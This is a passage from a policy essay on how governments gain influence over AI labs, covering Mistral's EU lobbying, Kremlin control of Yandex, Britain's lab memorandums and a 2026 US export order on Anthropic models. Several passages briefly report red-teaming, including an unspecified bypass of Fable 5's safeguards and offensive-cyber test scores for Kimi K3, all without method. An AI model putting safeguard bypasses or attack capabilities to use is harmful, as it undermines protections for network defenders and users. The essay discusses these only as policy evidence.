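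Mistral's work with AMIAD is the most direct evidence from a current lab. Mistral and AMIAD are researching multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), robotics, automation and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). AI that runs inside a vehicle or a drone has military uses, so the ministry may well have influenced the choice of topics. But Mistral also sells to manufacturers, who want robots and compact models too, and it would probably have worked on multimodal models anyway. The label of conditional support fits the joint projects, while Mistral still controls the rest of its research.

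Aleph Alpha's history suggests that public customers can also draw a lab away from research. The company had close ties to German authorities and strong political backing, yet it stopped building its own large language models and turned to helping clients use models from any maker. Competition from much richer labs was probably the main cause. But a ministry that wants a working assistant will pay for installation, security checks and staff training, and a company can provide these without building a model.

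## Regulatory favour and regulatory pressure

Mistral and Aleph Alpha also wanted lighter rules from their governments. A state can help a lab without spending money by changing a law, and it can use the same power to demand influence over the lab.

Regulatory favour is a tie in which the state writes, delays or enforces rules to benefit a particular lab. Regulatory pressure gives the state a say in a lab without buying shares, by withholding a permission the lab needs or threatening it with a new law. Ordinary enforcement, such as fining a lab for leaking customers' data, is neither, because the regulator is trying to stop the leaks and not to influence who runs the lab.

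### Japan's light rules

A light regime favours a lab only if it helps that lab more than its rivals. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone copy works for analysis, including model training, without the owner's permission. The exception covers commercial use, but not copying that unreasonably harms the owner's interests. OpenAI can rely on it as fully as Stockmark, a Japanese start-up in the GENIAC programme. Japan's parliament passed the exception in 2018, before the country had start-ups training large language models, so legislators can hardly have meant it to help a particular one.

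Japan's AI law of May 2025 is similarly general. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it imposes no fines. In October 2025, when people were using OpenAI's Sora 2 to make videos of well-known anime characters, Japanese ministers could ask OpenAI to prevent this but could not use the law to punish the company.

A rule that applies to every lab can still help some more than others. Permission to train on nearly anything is most useful to labs with the chips to do it, so Japan's copyright exception may well have helped American labs more than Japanese ones. The exception gives the Japanese government little leverage over either group, because neither has to ask for permission.

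### Mistral and the EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act should apply to the makers of foundation models as well as to companies that use AI for risky purposes such as hiring. Mistral was two months old and had 22 employees. Even so, its representatives soon met Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, and President Macron invited the company to dinner, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen an announcement based on it from the highest level of the state the next.

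Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, ran Mistral's EU relations and was its best-connected lobbyist. As a minister, he had said "we need more regulation", and in 2022 France, then chairing the EU's Council of member states, had drafted duties for general-purpose AI. In 2023 O helped to start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues. The senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral in parliament of trying to weaken the Act, PYMNTS reported, but that doesn't establish that O broke the restriction.

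At a meeting of Council officials on 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy openly rejected any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributed the change in position to pressure from national AI companies. Ten days later, Euractiv (2023) reported on a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". According to Agence Europe, labs would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies. There would be no penalties at first.

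The Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December, after 36 hours of negotiation. The final law treats general-purpose models in three ways:

- Every maker must document its models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.
- A maker that releases a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation.
- A maker whose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train must normally also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The open-licence exemption doesn't apply to such a model.

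Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the computing threshold. Mistral was then well below it. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so Mistral 7B, with 7.3 billion parameters, would have reached the threshold only after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 7.3 \times 10^{9}} \approx 228 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

which is far more text than any lab was using. But for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters that the company released in July 2024, the same sum gives 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model on about 15 trillion that year. The threshold therefore probably protected Mistral's largest models for only a few months.

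The threshold favoured Mistral over OpenAI, but France hadn't asked for it. The code proposed in the joint paper would have applied to large and small companies alike, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported, and would have spared OpenAI as much as Mistral. The three governments argued that exempting smaller European labs could make customers trust them less. The compromise gave Mistral a larger advantage over OpenAI than the light regime, similar to Japan's, that France was asking for on paper. Macron criticised the deal within days, and France accepted it only in February 2024. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

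Mistral's access to ministers, France's change of position and the final text are on record, but it is an inference that the access caused the change. Several other causes are plausible. Large American companies wanted much the same outcome and had excellent access of their own, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes. Italy joined France and Germany although it had no lab of Mistral's standing to protect. The Commission's first draft had already proposed regulating uses rather than models in 2021, before Mistral existed. ChatGPT was released between France's two positions and may have persuaded ministers that they had an industry to lose.

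The evidence is more direct for Germany. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should cover only the applications of models, and the German government adopted this position. Even this shows only that the government agreed with Aleph Alpha, not that it would have decided differently without the lobbying.

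A deal with Microsoft then weakened the case for protecting Mistral as an independent European lab. In February 2024, two months after the negotiations, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute its models. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been discussing the deal while Mistral was lobbying. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. That was a reasonable question given the timing, but the timing alone doesn't show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf.

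### Later delays to the Act

Mistral has since both asked for a delay and accepted the rules. In July 2025 Mensch and dozens of other European executives called for a two-year pause in the Act, including the duties on general-purpose models due that August. The Commission refused. About a week later Mistral said it would sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with those duties. Meta declined to sign it. The duties took effect on time, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine labs for breaking them.

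The French government concentrated instead on the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. In November 2025 France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to these rules. The next day the Commission proposed delaying most of them by up to 16 months, as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) argued that the package reflected the demands of large technology companies. Such a delay helps Mistral when it builds a recruitment tool for a client, but it helps OpenAI and SAP in the same way, so it is closer to a light regime than to favour.

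### How Russia gained a veto over Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and trains the YandexGPT language models. It spent 55 billion roubles (about $670 million) on its AI assistant, Alice AI, in 2025, according to its *Annual Report — 2025*. Until 2024 its parent company was Dutch and listed on Nasdaq, which halted trading in its shares in February 2022. But nearly all its revenue came from Russia, and it was exposed to pressure because it could not move its Russian users abroad.

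Sberbank had held a one-euro special share in Yandex since 2009, and in 2018 it reportedly wanted a controlling stake. The Bell's *State-owned Sberbank in bid to take controlling stake in Yandex* cites a source who said that Sberbank presented a takeover as protection for Yandex, for example from competitors. Yandex had just had a dispute with another state-owned company, Gazprom-Media, that led to a threat to ban Yandex's video service.

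The more effective threat was a 2019 parliamentary bill to cap foreign ownership of Yandex at 20 percent. That November Yandex announced a new Public Interest Foundation, which would take over Sberbank's special share with wider powers. The foundation could stop anyone from accumulating more than 10 percent of the votes. It could also veto the sale of important intellectual property or the transfer of Russian users' data to foreign companies, according to bne IntelliNews' *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*. Meduza's *So we aren't shaken* (2019) reported that, according to the newspaper Vedomosti's sources, Yandex had negotiated the details with the presidential administration and the Kremlin had approved them. The bill's sponsor then withdrew it.

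A threat like this can be worth giving in to even if the state probably won't carry it out. An owner who expects to lose *L* with probability *p* should accept any concession that costs less than *pL*. Yandex was worth about $11 billion. If its owners saw a one-in-five chance of a law that would halve its value, they should have conceded anything that cost less than

$$0.2 \times 5.5 = 1.1 \text{ billion dollars}$$

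These odds are invented, but a government gives up almost nothing by drafting a bill, and investors give up little by accepting a veto over intellectual property if they never meant to sell it.

It is debatable whether the veto belongs to the state. The foundation is formally a private body run by 11 Russian citizens, according to *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*, but the political analyst Stanovaya (2019) concluded that the deal gave the state greater control. This seems right, since the Kremlin helped design the arrangement and the foundation's members live under Russian law, though they might not always vote as a minister would.

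### The sale of 2024

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Yandex's Dutch parent decided that it could no longer own the Russian business. Yandex N.V.'s *Shareholder Circular* (2024), the document in which the parent asked shareholders to approve a sale, gives a price of 475 billion roubles, or about $5.2 billion. Russian rules required a discount of at least 50 percent for sellers from "unfriendly" countries, so the assessed value was about

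$$\frac{475}{1-0.5} = 950 \text{ billion roubles}$$

The discount equalled the price the buyers paid. The government later raised the minimum discount to 60 percent, according to Cleary Gottlieb, so a later sale at the same valuation would have brought the seller only 380 billion roubles.

The seller also needed approval from six state bodies or officials, as well as a vote in favour from the Public Interest Foundation. A government commission had to agree unanimously, so the presidential administration, the economy ministry, the finance ministry and the central bank each had a veto. The antitrust service had to consent, and President Putin had to approve the deal personally because the group included a small bank. The seller also had reason to fear staying in Russia, which had recently taken temporary control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg.

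The buyers were a consortium of private Russian investors. Yandex's managers took 35 percent of it, the investor Alexander Chachava 25 percent, a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil 15 percent, and two other businessmen the rest. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said it was important that the company's Russian management would be the main owner, according to The Kyiv Independent. The sale closed in July 2024.

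The Dutch parent, now called Nebius, kept four businesses outside Russia, including an AI cloud service, and about 1,300 staff, some of whom could have developed Yandex's technology further. The technology itself stayed in Russia with the businesses there, and Nebius received only temporary licences to it, which expired during 2024.

### Who controls Yandex now

The foundation also has a special share in the new Russian parent company. According to Yandex's *2024 Annual report* (2025), this foundation can appoint two of the ten directors and block anyone from acquiring more than 10 percent of the ordinary shares, and its powers in matters of public interest have not changed. A separate foundation for the managers appoints two more directors, nominates candidates for chief executive, and must consent before a chief executive can be dismissed early. Under these rules, the managers have more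 control over who runs Yandex than the Public Interest Foundation does.

Two changes in November 2026 left this structure in place. Chachava, whose stake had reached 19.69 percent, left the board after the EU imposed sanctions on him, according to Kommersant's *Александр Чачава покинул совет директоров «Яндекса»* (2026). Alexander Kalin sold the company through which he held 6.8 percent of Yandex to Olga Bulantseva and Andrei Mordavchenkov, according to CNews's *Новый акционер «Яндекса» не продержался и двух лет* (2026). The foundation can object only to larger stakes.

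| Question | Mistral, counting only regulatory favour | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | Its staff, and anyone for published models | Its staff, and anyone for published models |
| Who can stop a transfer? | The company | The company; the Public Interest Foundation for important intellectual property; the Russian state for many deals with foreigners |
| Who can replace the head? | The company's owners and directors | The company's owners and directors, but only with the managers' foundation's consent |
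| Who can change the research plan? | The company | The company's managers and board |

Regulatory favour therefore leaves Mistral in control of both its unpublished weights and its research direction. The Russian state holds a veto over Yandex's unpublished weights, though the company still formally controls its research direction. The commission that approved Yandex's sale can set targets for buyers, such as keeping a company's main lines of business, but no targets for Yandex's research are publicly known.

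Pressure can still change what a company works on. A Russian law made news aggregators liable for stories from outlets that had not registered with the state, and in 2022 Yandex sold its news service to a rival, VK. No comparable case involving Yandex's language models is on record. A manager who remembers what happened to the news service might avoid a politically risky project without being told to, though outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect.

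### Which side has the influence

A state usually loses its leverage over a lab once it has granted a regulatory favour. South Korea can threaten to withhold a team's chips every six months, but France cannot reverse a loosening of the AI Act that benefits Mistral unless the European Parliament and enough other member states agree. A reversal would also tighten the rules for every other lab in Europe. Mistral still has things the government wants, including expertise and the prestige of a national success.

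As with the power plant and the coal mine, each side's alternatives matter. In 2023 France had only one leading language-model lab, Mistral, which could raise money from American investors. Russia had a second lab in Sberbank, while Yandex had no comparable market for its search engine outside Russia. This helps explain why Mistral could ask its government for help, while Yandex had to make concessions to its own.

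Labs also have influence because officials who don't understand a technical rule well tend to follow the advice of someone who does, just as an uninformed minister follows the head of a state-owned lab. That advice may reflect the adviser's interests even if it is honest. In France, Mensch and O both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, along with people from Google and Meta.

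Even in Russia, the state and the company influence each other. The Kremlin wanted Russian managers to own Yandex, and those managers obtained a share of the company at half its assessed value and a veto over the chief executive's dismissal. They may now be harder to replace than the foreign shareholders were.

### Capture or industrial policy

Capture means that a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that anyone alleging it must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused the move. The French case meets the last requirement best, because Mistral lobbied openly for lighter rules and had the access to be heard. The first requirement is much harder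 to meet, because people disagree about whether strict duties on small labs in 2023 would have served Europeans.

A sincere industrial policy would look similar at first, because a government that wants a national lab will consult it. The difference should appear later, in whether the government asks for anything in return and whether it can refuse the lab. South Korea eliminated Naver Cloud, one of its best-known technology companies, from a contest meant to create national champions. France isn't known to have attached any condition to its support for Mistral in Brussels, such as a limit on selling to American companies, and Mistral faced no visible penalty for its deal with Microsoft.

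Internal papers would be better evidence than further lists of meetings. The case for capture would weaken if they showed that French officials had drafted their November position before meeting Mistral, or had estimated what the Parliament's rules would cost several kinds of company, but it would be considerably stronger if officials had copied the company's wording and consulted nobody who disagreed.

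Another useful test is which side the government takes when Mistral's interests conflict with those of other French industries. Mensch has said that the Act shouldn't force Mistral to disclose business secrets, while publishers and musicians want to know which works labs have used for training. It would be hard to call the French government captured if it backed strict disclosure against Mistral's interests.

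## Partnerships between host governments and foreign labs

Britain has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are all American or American-owned and train some of the world's most capable models. It has no independent lab of Mistral's standing to favour instead.

This form of tie requires an arrangement between the host government and the lab. A lab that merely opens an office in London has no partnership with the British state, and a ministry that only buys subscriptions is a customer. Host governments can get four different things from a partnership, sometimes several at once:

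- A memorandum sets out what the government and the lab intend to do together. Usually neither can sue the other for failing to do it.
- Early access lets a government's researchers test a model for dangers before the lab releases it.
- A data centre in the host country trains or runs the lab's models on local land and electricity.
- Investment makes firms from the host country shareholders in the lab.

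Investment ties a lab to a state only if the state has some say over the investor. SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it is a private company, so the stake gave the Japanese government no votes. Abu Dhabi has much closer links to MGX, but MGX's stakes in American labs bring very little control.

### Britain's three memorandums

The British science ministry signed all three agreements in 2025. None of them is legally binding.

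| Lab | Date | Main subjects | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Public services, science, security research | To explore how its Claude models could help people find government information and services |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | AI in government and business, data centres, security research | To develop a programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute |
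| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Science, education, public services, security research | To give British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models, and to open an automated materials laboratory in 2026 |

Google DeepMind promised the most, or at least the things easiest to check. Biologists can tell whether they have the model access it promised, but it would be hard to show that OpenAI has failed to "explore" something.

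Later events show that a memorandum commits the parties to little. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, its main website, but this took a separate decision. OpenAI had discussed infrastructure in its memorandum, and in September 2025 it announced a British data-centre project, Stargate UK, with Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale. It paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation, and the memorandum contained nothing that ministers could enforce.

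The three agreements don't give Britain a copy of any lab's weights, a say over their sale, or a guarantee that a model will stay available. They may still be worth having, because an official who already knows the right people at Anthropic can get an answer in an afternoon when a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computers.

### What the AI Security Institute gets

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a network. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff normally test a model through the lab's servers, without holding its weights. No British law requires a lab to submit a model, so the institute depends on the labs' cooperation.

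Labs have often given Britain's institute extensive access to their models. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company worked with the institute, the US government and private testers on the model's safeguards, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate Anthropic's Mythos model early on, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading closed models. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

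In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute new models before release, which showed that this access depended on Washington as well as on the labs. Stan (2026) quoted the reason given, "because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the labs shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

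The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Politico, reported that the labs did not object and that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. About two weeks later, the administration reversed its request. American developers can again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

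The White House had only made a request, but two labs that had signed memorandums with Britain complied anyway. The European Union has a stronger position on paper, because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A lab that refused would risk a fine or exclusion from the European market. Britain could pass a similar law, but it would have to decide what to do if a lab withdrew a model from British users rather than submit it for evaluation.

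### OpenAI's country programme and Stargate UAE

OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offers governments help building data centres, versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs, and support for local start-ups. In return, OpenAI wanted partner countries to invest in Stargate, its network of very large data centres, which would mean investing partly in the United States.

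Ownership of these data centres varies. Under the plan announced for Norway in July 2025, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would jointly own the data centre, and OpenAI would be a customer. In Germany, OpenAI and SAP planned a service for public bodies that would use Microsoft's technology and run on the servers of Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary.

Stargate UAE is the largest of the foreign projects. Its partners announced it in May 2025 as a one-gigawatt cluster inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 builds the site through its data-centre company, Khazna, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, operate the cluster. The US Commerce Department insisted on this division, promising that American companies would run the campus's data centres.

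The partners did not say in their announcement who would own the chips or whether OpenAI would store model weights in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI serves ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi, a copy of the model's weights must be there while it runs, because a chip needs the weights in memory to run the model. OpenAI could limit the risk to the weights by encrypting them or by keeping its most valuable models in the United States.

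Having the model's weights in its building gives G42 very little leverage. As the owner, it can decide who enters and, eventually, whether to renew the arrangement. In an extreme case, the UAE could seize the machines, but it might find only encrypted files. It would certainly lose the engineers who maintain the model, and probably its supply of American chips. OpenAI could still serve its Gulf customers from another country, though more slowly.

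Chatham House takes a more favourable view of the project, describing the UAE as having negotiated from strength and traded "aspirations of full technological independence" for privileged access to American technology. That is a reasonable account of what the UAE wanted, but its access still depends on machines that an American company operates.

### Google DeepMind in London

Google, a US company, controls Google DeepMind, although the lab has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. Demis Hassabis and two others founded DeepMind there in 2010, and Hassabis still runs it from the city. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California. The combined lab makes the Gemini models.

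DeepMind's founders tried for years to get a legal structure that would make the company more independent of Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021. The founders had scientific reputation and the loyalty of the staff, but they failed because Google owned the company and could refuse.

The British government has less to bargain with than DeepMind's founders had. It can offer the lab hospitals, schools and scientific data to work with, and it sets the visa rules for researchers the lab wants to hire. The National Security and Investment Act might let ministers block some transfers of technology to outside buyers. But ministers can't appoint the lab's head, choose its next model or order Google to keep a copy of Gemini in Britain.

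If Google moved the research to California, many of the London staff would stay in Britain and could work for someone else or start a lab. Arthur Mensch worked at Google DeepMind in Paris before he co-founded Mistral, so France got a lab of its own partly because a foreign one had hired and trained researchers there. This benefits the host country, but it usually takes years, and a government can't plan on it.

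Google DeepMind's weights and research direction are therefore under foreign control. However, its scientists' location makes it more awkward for the US to restrict foreign access to its models. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered even the company's own foreign employees. If Google had received the same order for a Gemini model, British researchers in London would have needed an American licence to open a model they had helped to train.

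### The American order of June 2026

That order tested every partnership with an American lab at once. The main events took less than a month:

- On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of powerful models before release, lasting up to 30 days.
- On 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.
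- On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners".
- On 30 June, the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide. It capped usage at half the normal weekly limits until 7 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

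Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, so officials feared that foreign users could bypass them and use Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

The trusted partners were more than 100 American companies and institutions that regained access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a British engineer could use Mythos 5 again at an American power company but not at a British one. Britain had received no exemption from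 the original order, even though the institute had worked on Fable's safeguards.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The department can send one without publishing a rule or consulting anyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither power had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

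The department also had to treat access to a model as an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer crosses the border. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user of Fable never sees its weights, design or source code.

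The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But programmers can also, with effort, work out source code from a finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless found the government's authority plausible, but called the facts murky. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later, which left the question unsettled.

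Handing over weights is different because they are the technology itself, so giving them to a foreigner probably does count as a release. The American government would therefore have a stronger legal basis for stopping OpenAI from sending weights to Abu Dhabi than it had for stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 over the internet. If a host government persuades a lab to store weights locally, the files are physically closer, but Washington has an easier legal route to controlling them.

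### The rule today

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer require a licence. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

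There is also no general export rule for weights. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, covering closed models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, but the government never enforced it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The new rule concerns chips and data centres. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-headquartered companies that file reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Brazil, for example, may now find it easier to host an American company's data centre than to get advanced chips for one owned by a Brazilian company.

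Informal US control has grown in the meantime. In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the US government's request. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Together with the September request about the British institute, these reports suggest that whether a lab can keep its promise to a host government now depends largely on Washington.

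Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still has no trusted, standard process for judging a model's security risks, and so resorts to emergency controls and private pressure. A host government can't easily prepare for such decisions because it has no published threshold to monitor.

### Access without control

The argument against relying on partnerships is that a host government can use a model but makes no decisions about it. The answers to the four questions support this.

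| Question | OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | Google DeepMind in London |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights? | OpenAI's staff, and perhaps Oracle's | Google's staff, some of them in London |
| Who can stop a transfer? | OpenAI and the US government | Alphabet, the US government and, in some cases, British ministers |
| Who can replace the head? | OpenAI's board | Alphabet |
| Who can change the research plan? | OpenAI's managers and board | The lab's managers and Alphabet |

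Both partnerships leave model weights and research under foreign control. The June order also showed that the location of the servers matters less than one might expect. Companies that used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of where the servers were. If OpenAI received a similar order, it would have to stop serving Emiratis even from a data center in Abu Dhabi.

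Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, objects to calling the order a "kill switch" against Europe. He argues that it may have been a legitimate or a clumsy response to a security problem, but it didn't single out allies, and American customers lost the models too. He is probably right about the motive, but it made no difference to a hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the order, a measure against hacking, also took the models away from people defending networks.

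Host governments have several ways to improve their position, and none of them is worthless.

Host governments can ask for guarantees of access. Chatham House recommends bilateral agreements that specify access and the conditions under which either side may suspend it. An agreement with the lab alone can secure notice, refunds and help with moving to another supplier, but no lab can promise to disobey American law. Guarantees against legal restrictions would have to come from the US government, and Britain's experience with such agreements is discouraging. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, which was not legally binding, and the US government suspended it three months later during a trade dispute.

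A ministry can also run the model on its own machines, as the French armed forces do with Mistral's models. Google sells a version of Gemini that works without an internet connection, so Google can't switch it off remotely. A ministry that buys it still depends on Google for newer versions and repairs, and an American order could stop both. Using a copy the ministry already holds would involve no new shipment, but it could still become a legal problem for Google if American officials treat every use of a model as an export.

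Some hosts have resources that labs need, such as the UAE's cheap energy, land and money, or Norway's hydroelectric power. A foreign investor's bargaining position is normally strongest before it builds. The host's position improves afterwards, because the investor can't move assets such as a mine. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Stargate UAE may reverse this pattern, because G42 is building the site and much of the immovable investment is therefore presumably Emirati, while OpenAI can quickly move its model weights elsewhere. The UAE should therefore get its guarantees before it finishes the remaining gigawatts of capacity.

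Skill at testing models is a less obvious asset. The labs want the British institute's findings because its testers catch flaws that would embarrass the labs later, and the American government has published work jointly with the institute. This may help explain why the White House reversed its September request so quickly, though British pressure could explain it equally well. The findings also give Britain slight influence over a lab's research, since a lab that learns of a weakness in its safeguards will assign people to fix it. They don't give Britain influence over which models a lab trains.

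### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Open-weight models are the remaining fallback, and they are central to the strategy that Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, proposed in August 2026. They argue that a country which can't afford to train frontier models should combine several partial protections:

- guarantees of continued access, negotiated between governments, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies
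- domestic computers that can run models for the government and for essential services
- open weights stored at home, ready to replace a foreign service
- computing power shared with other countries
- training for people who can test, adapt and operate models, and reasons for them to stay
- ordinary computer security, such as prompt repairs and well-managed passwords

For important systems, they recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model. Operators should regularly practise switching to the fallback. If another order like June's arrived, a hospital would temporarily have a worse model instead of none.

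The costs are modest by the standards of the industry. They put domestic computers for running models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and independent testing and training at tens of millions a year. A rough calculation supports the first figure. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 chips to run it, and Woodward and Rogoyski price a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. One running copy would therefore need equipment worth

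$$64 \times \$30{,}000 \approx \$1.9 \text{ million} \quad\text{to}\quad 64 \times \$50{,}000 = \$3.2 \text{ million}$$

A government would need many copies to serve a whole civil service, but even fifty would cost at most $160 million.

Kimi K3 is weakest as a fallback in cyber defence, where they think a country needs it most, because their main worry is that hostile hackers will have better AI than a country's defenders. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. On a simulated company network, it got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which no open-weight model had done before. A country that switched to Kimi K3 could still translate documents and write code, but it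 would find fewer of its own security flaws than someone using Mythos would.

Choosing a second supplier is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that in any year there is a chance *c* of an American order that covers all American labs, and a chance *p* that something else interrupts a particular lab. A customer with two American suppliers loses both with probability

$$c + (1-c)\,p^2$$

If *c* and *p* are both 5 percent, the risk is about 5.2 percent, compared with 9.8 percent for a customer with one supplier. Adding more American labs could never bring it below 5 percent. These odds are invented, but they illustrate why Woodward and Rogoyski want a supplier from another country. A European defence ministry is unlikely to send its work to servers in China, the obvious alternative, so its second supplier would in practice have to be Mistral or Cohere, or a Chinese model running on the ministry's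 own machines.

The history Woodward and Rogoyski describe also counts against the first layer of their strategy, which is a promise. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because such assurances are "never fully credible", as Woodward and Rogoyski write. If that is true of satellites, it is hard to see why a promise about AI models would satisfy anyone. They would reply that a promise is only one layer among several, which is fair, but it is the only layer that would preserve access to the best models.

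Countries that use open-weight models also depend on foreign labs to publish them and on foreign governments not to restrict them. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough chips to run them. If new open models stopped appearing, a country relying on its last download would eventually have to train a successor itself or go back to a foreign lab for access.

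## How well the form predicts the end state

The form of the tie correctly predicts that Britain decides almost nothing about Google DeepMind's models and that the Saudi state can decide almost everything about the models HUMAIN trains itself. Most labs are less clear-cut, partly because they have several ties.

The table lists twelve labs with their current ties. The weights column covers only unpublished models.

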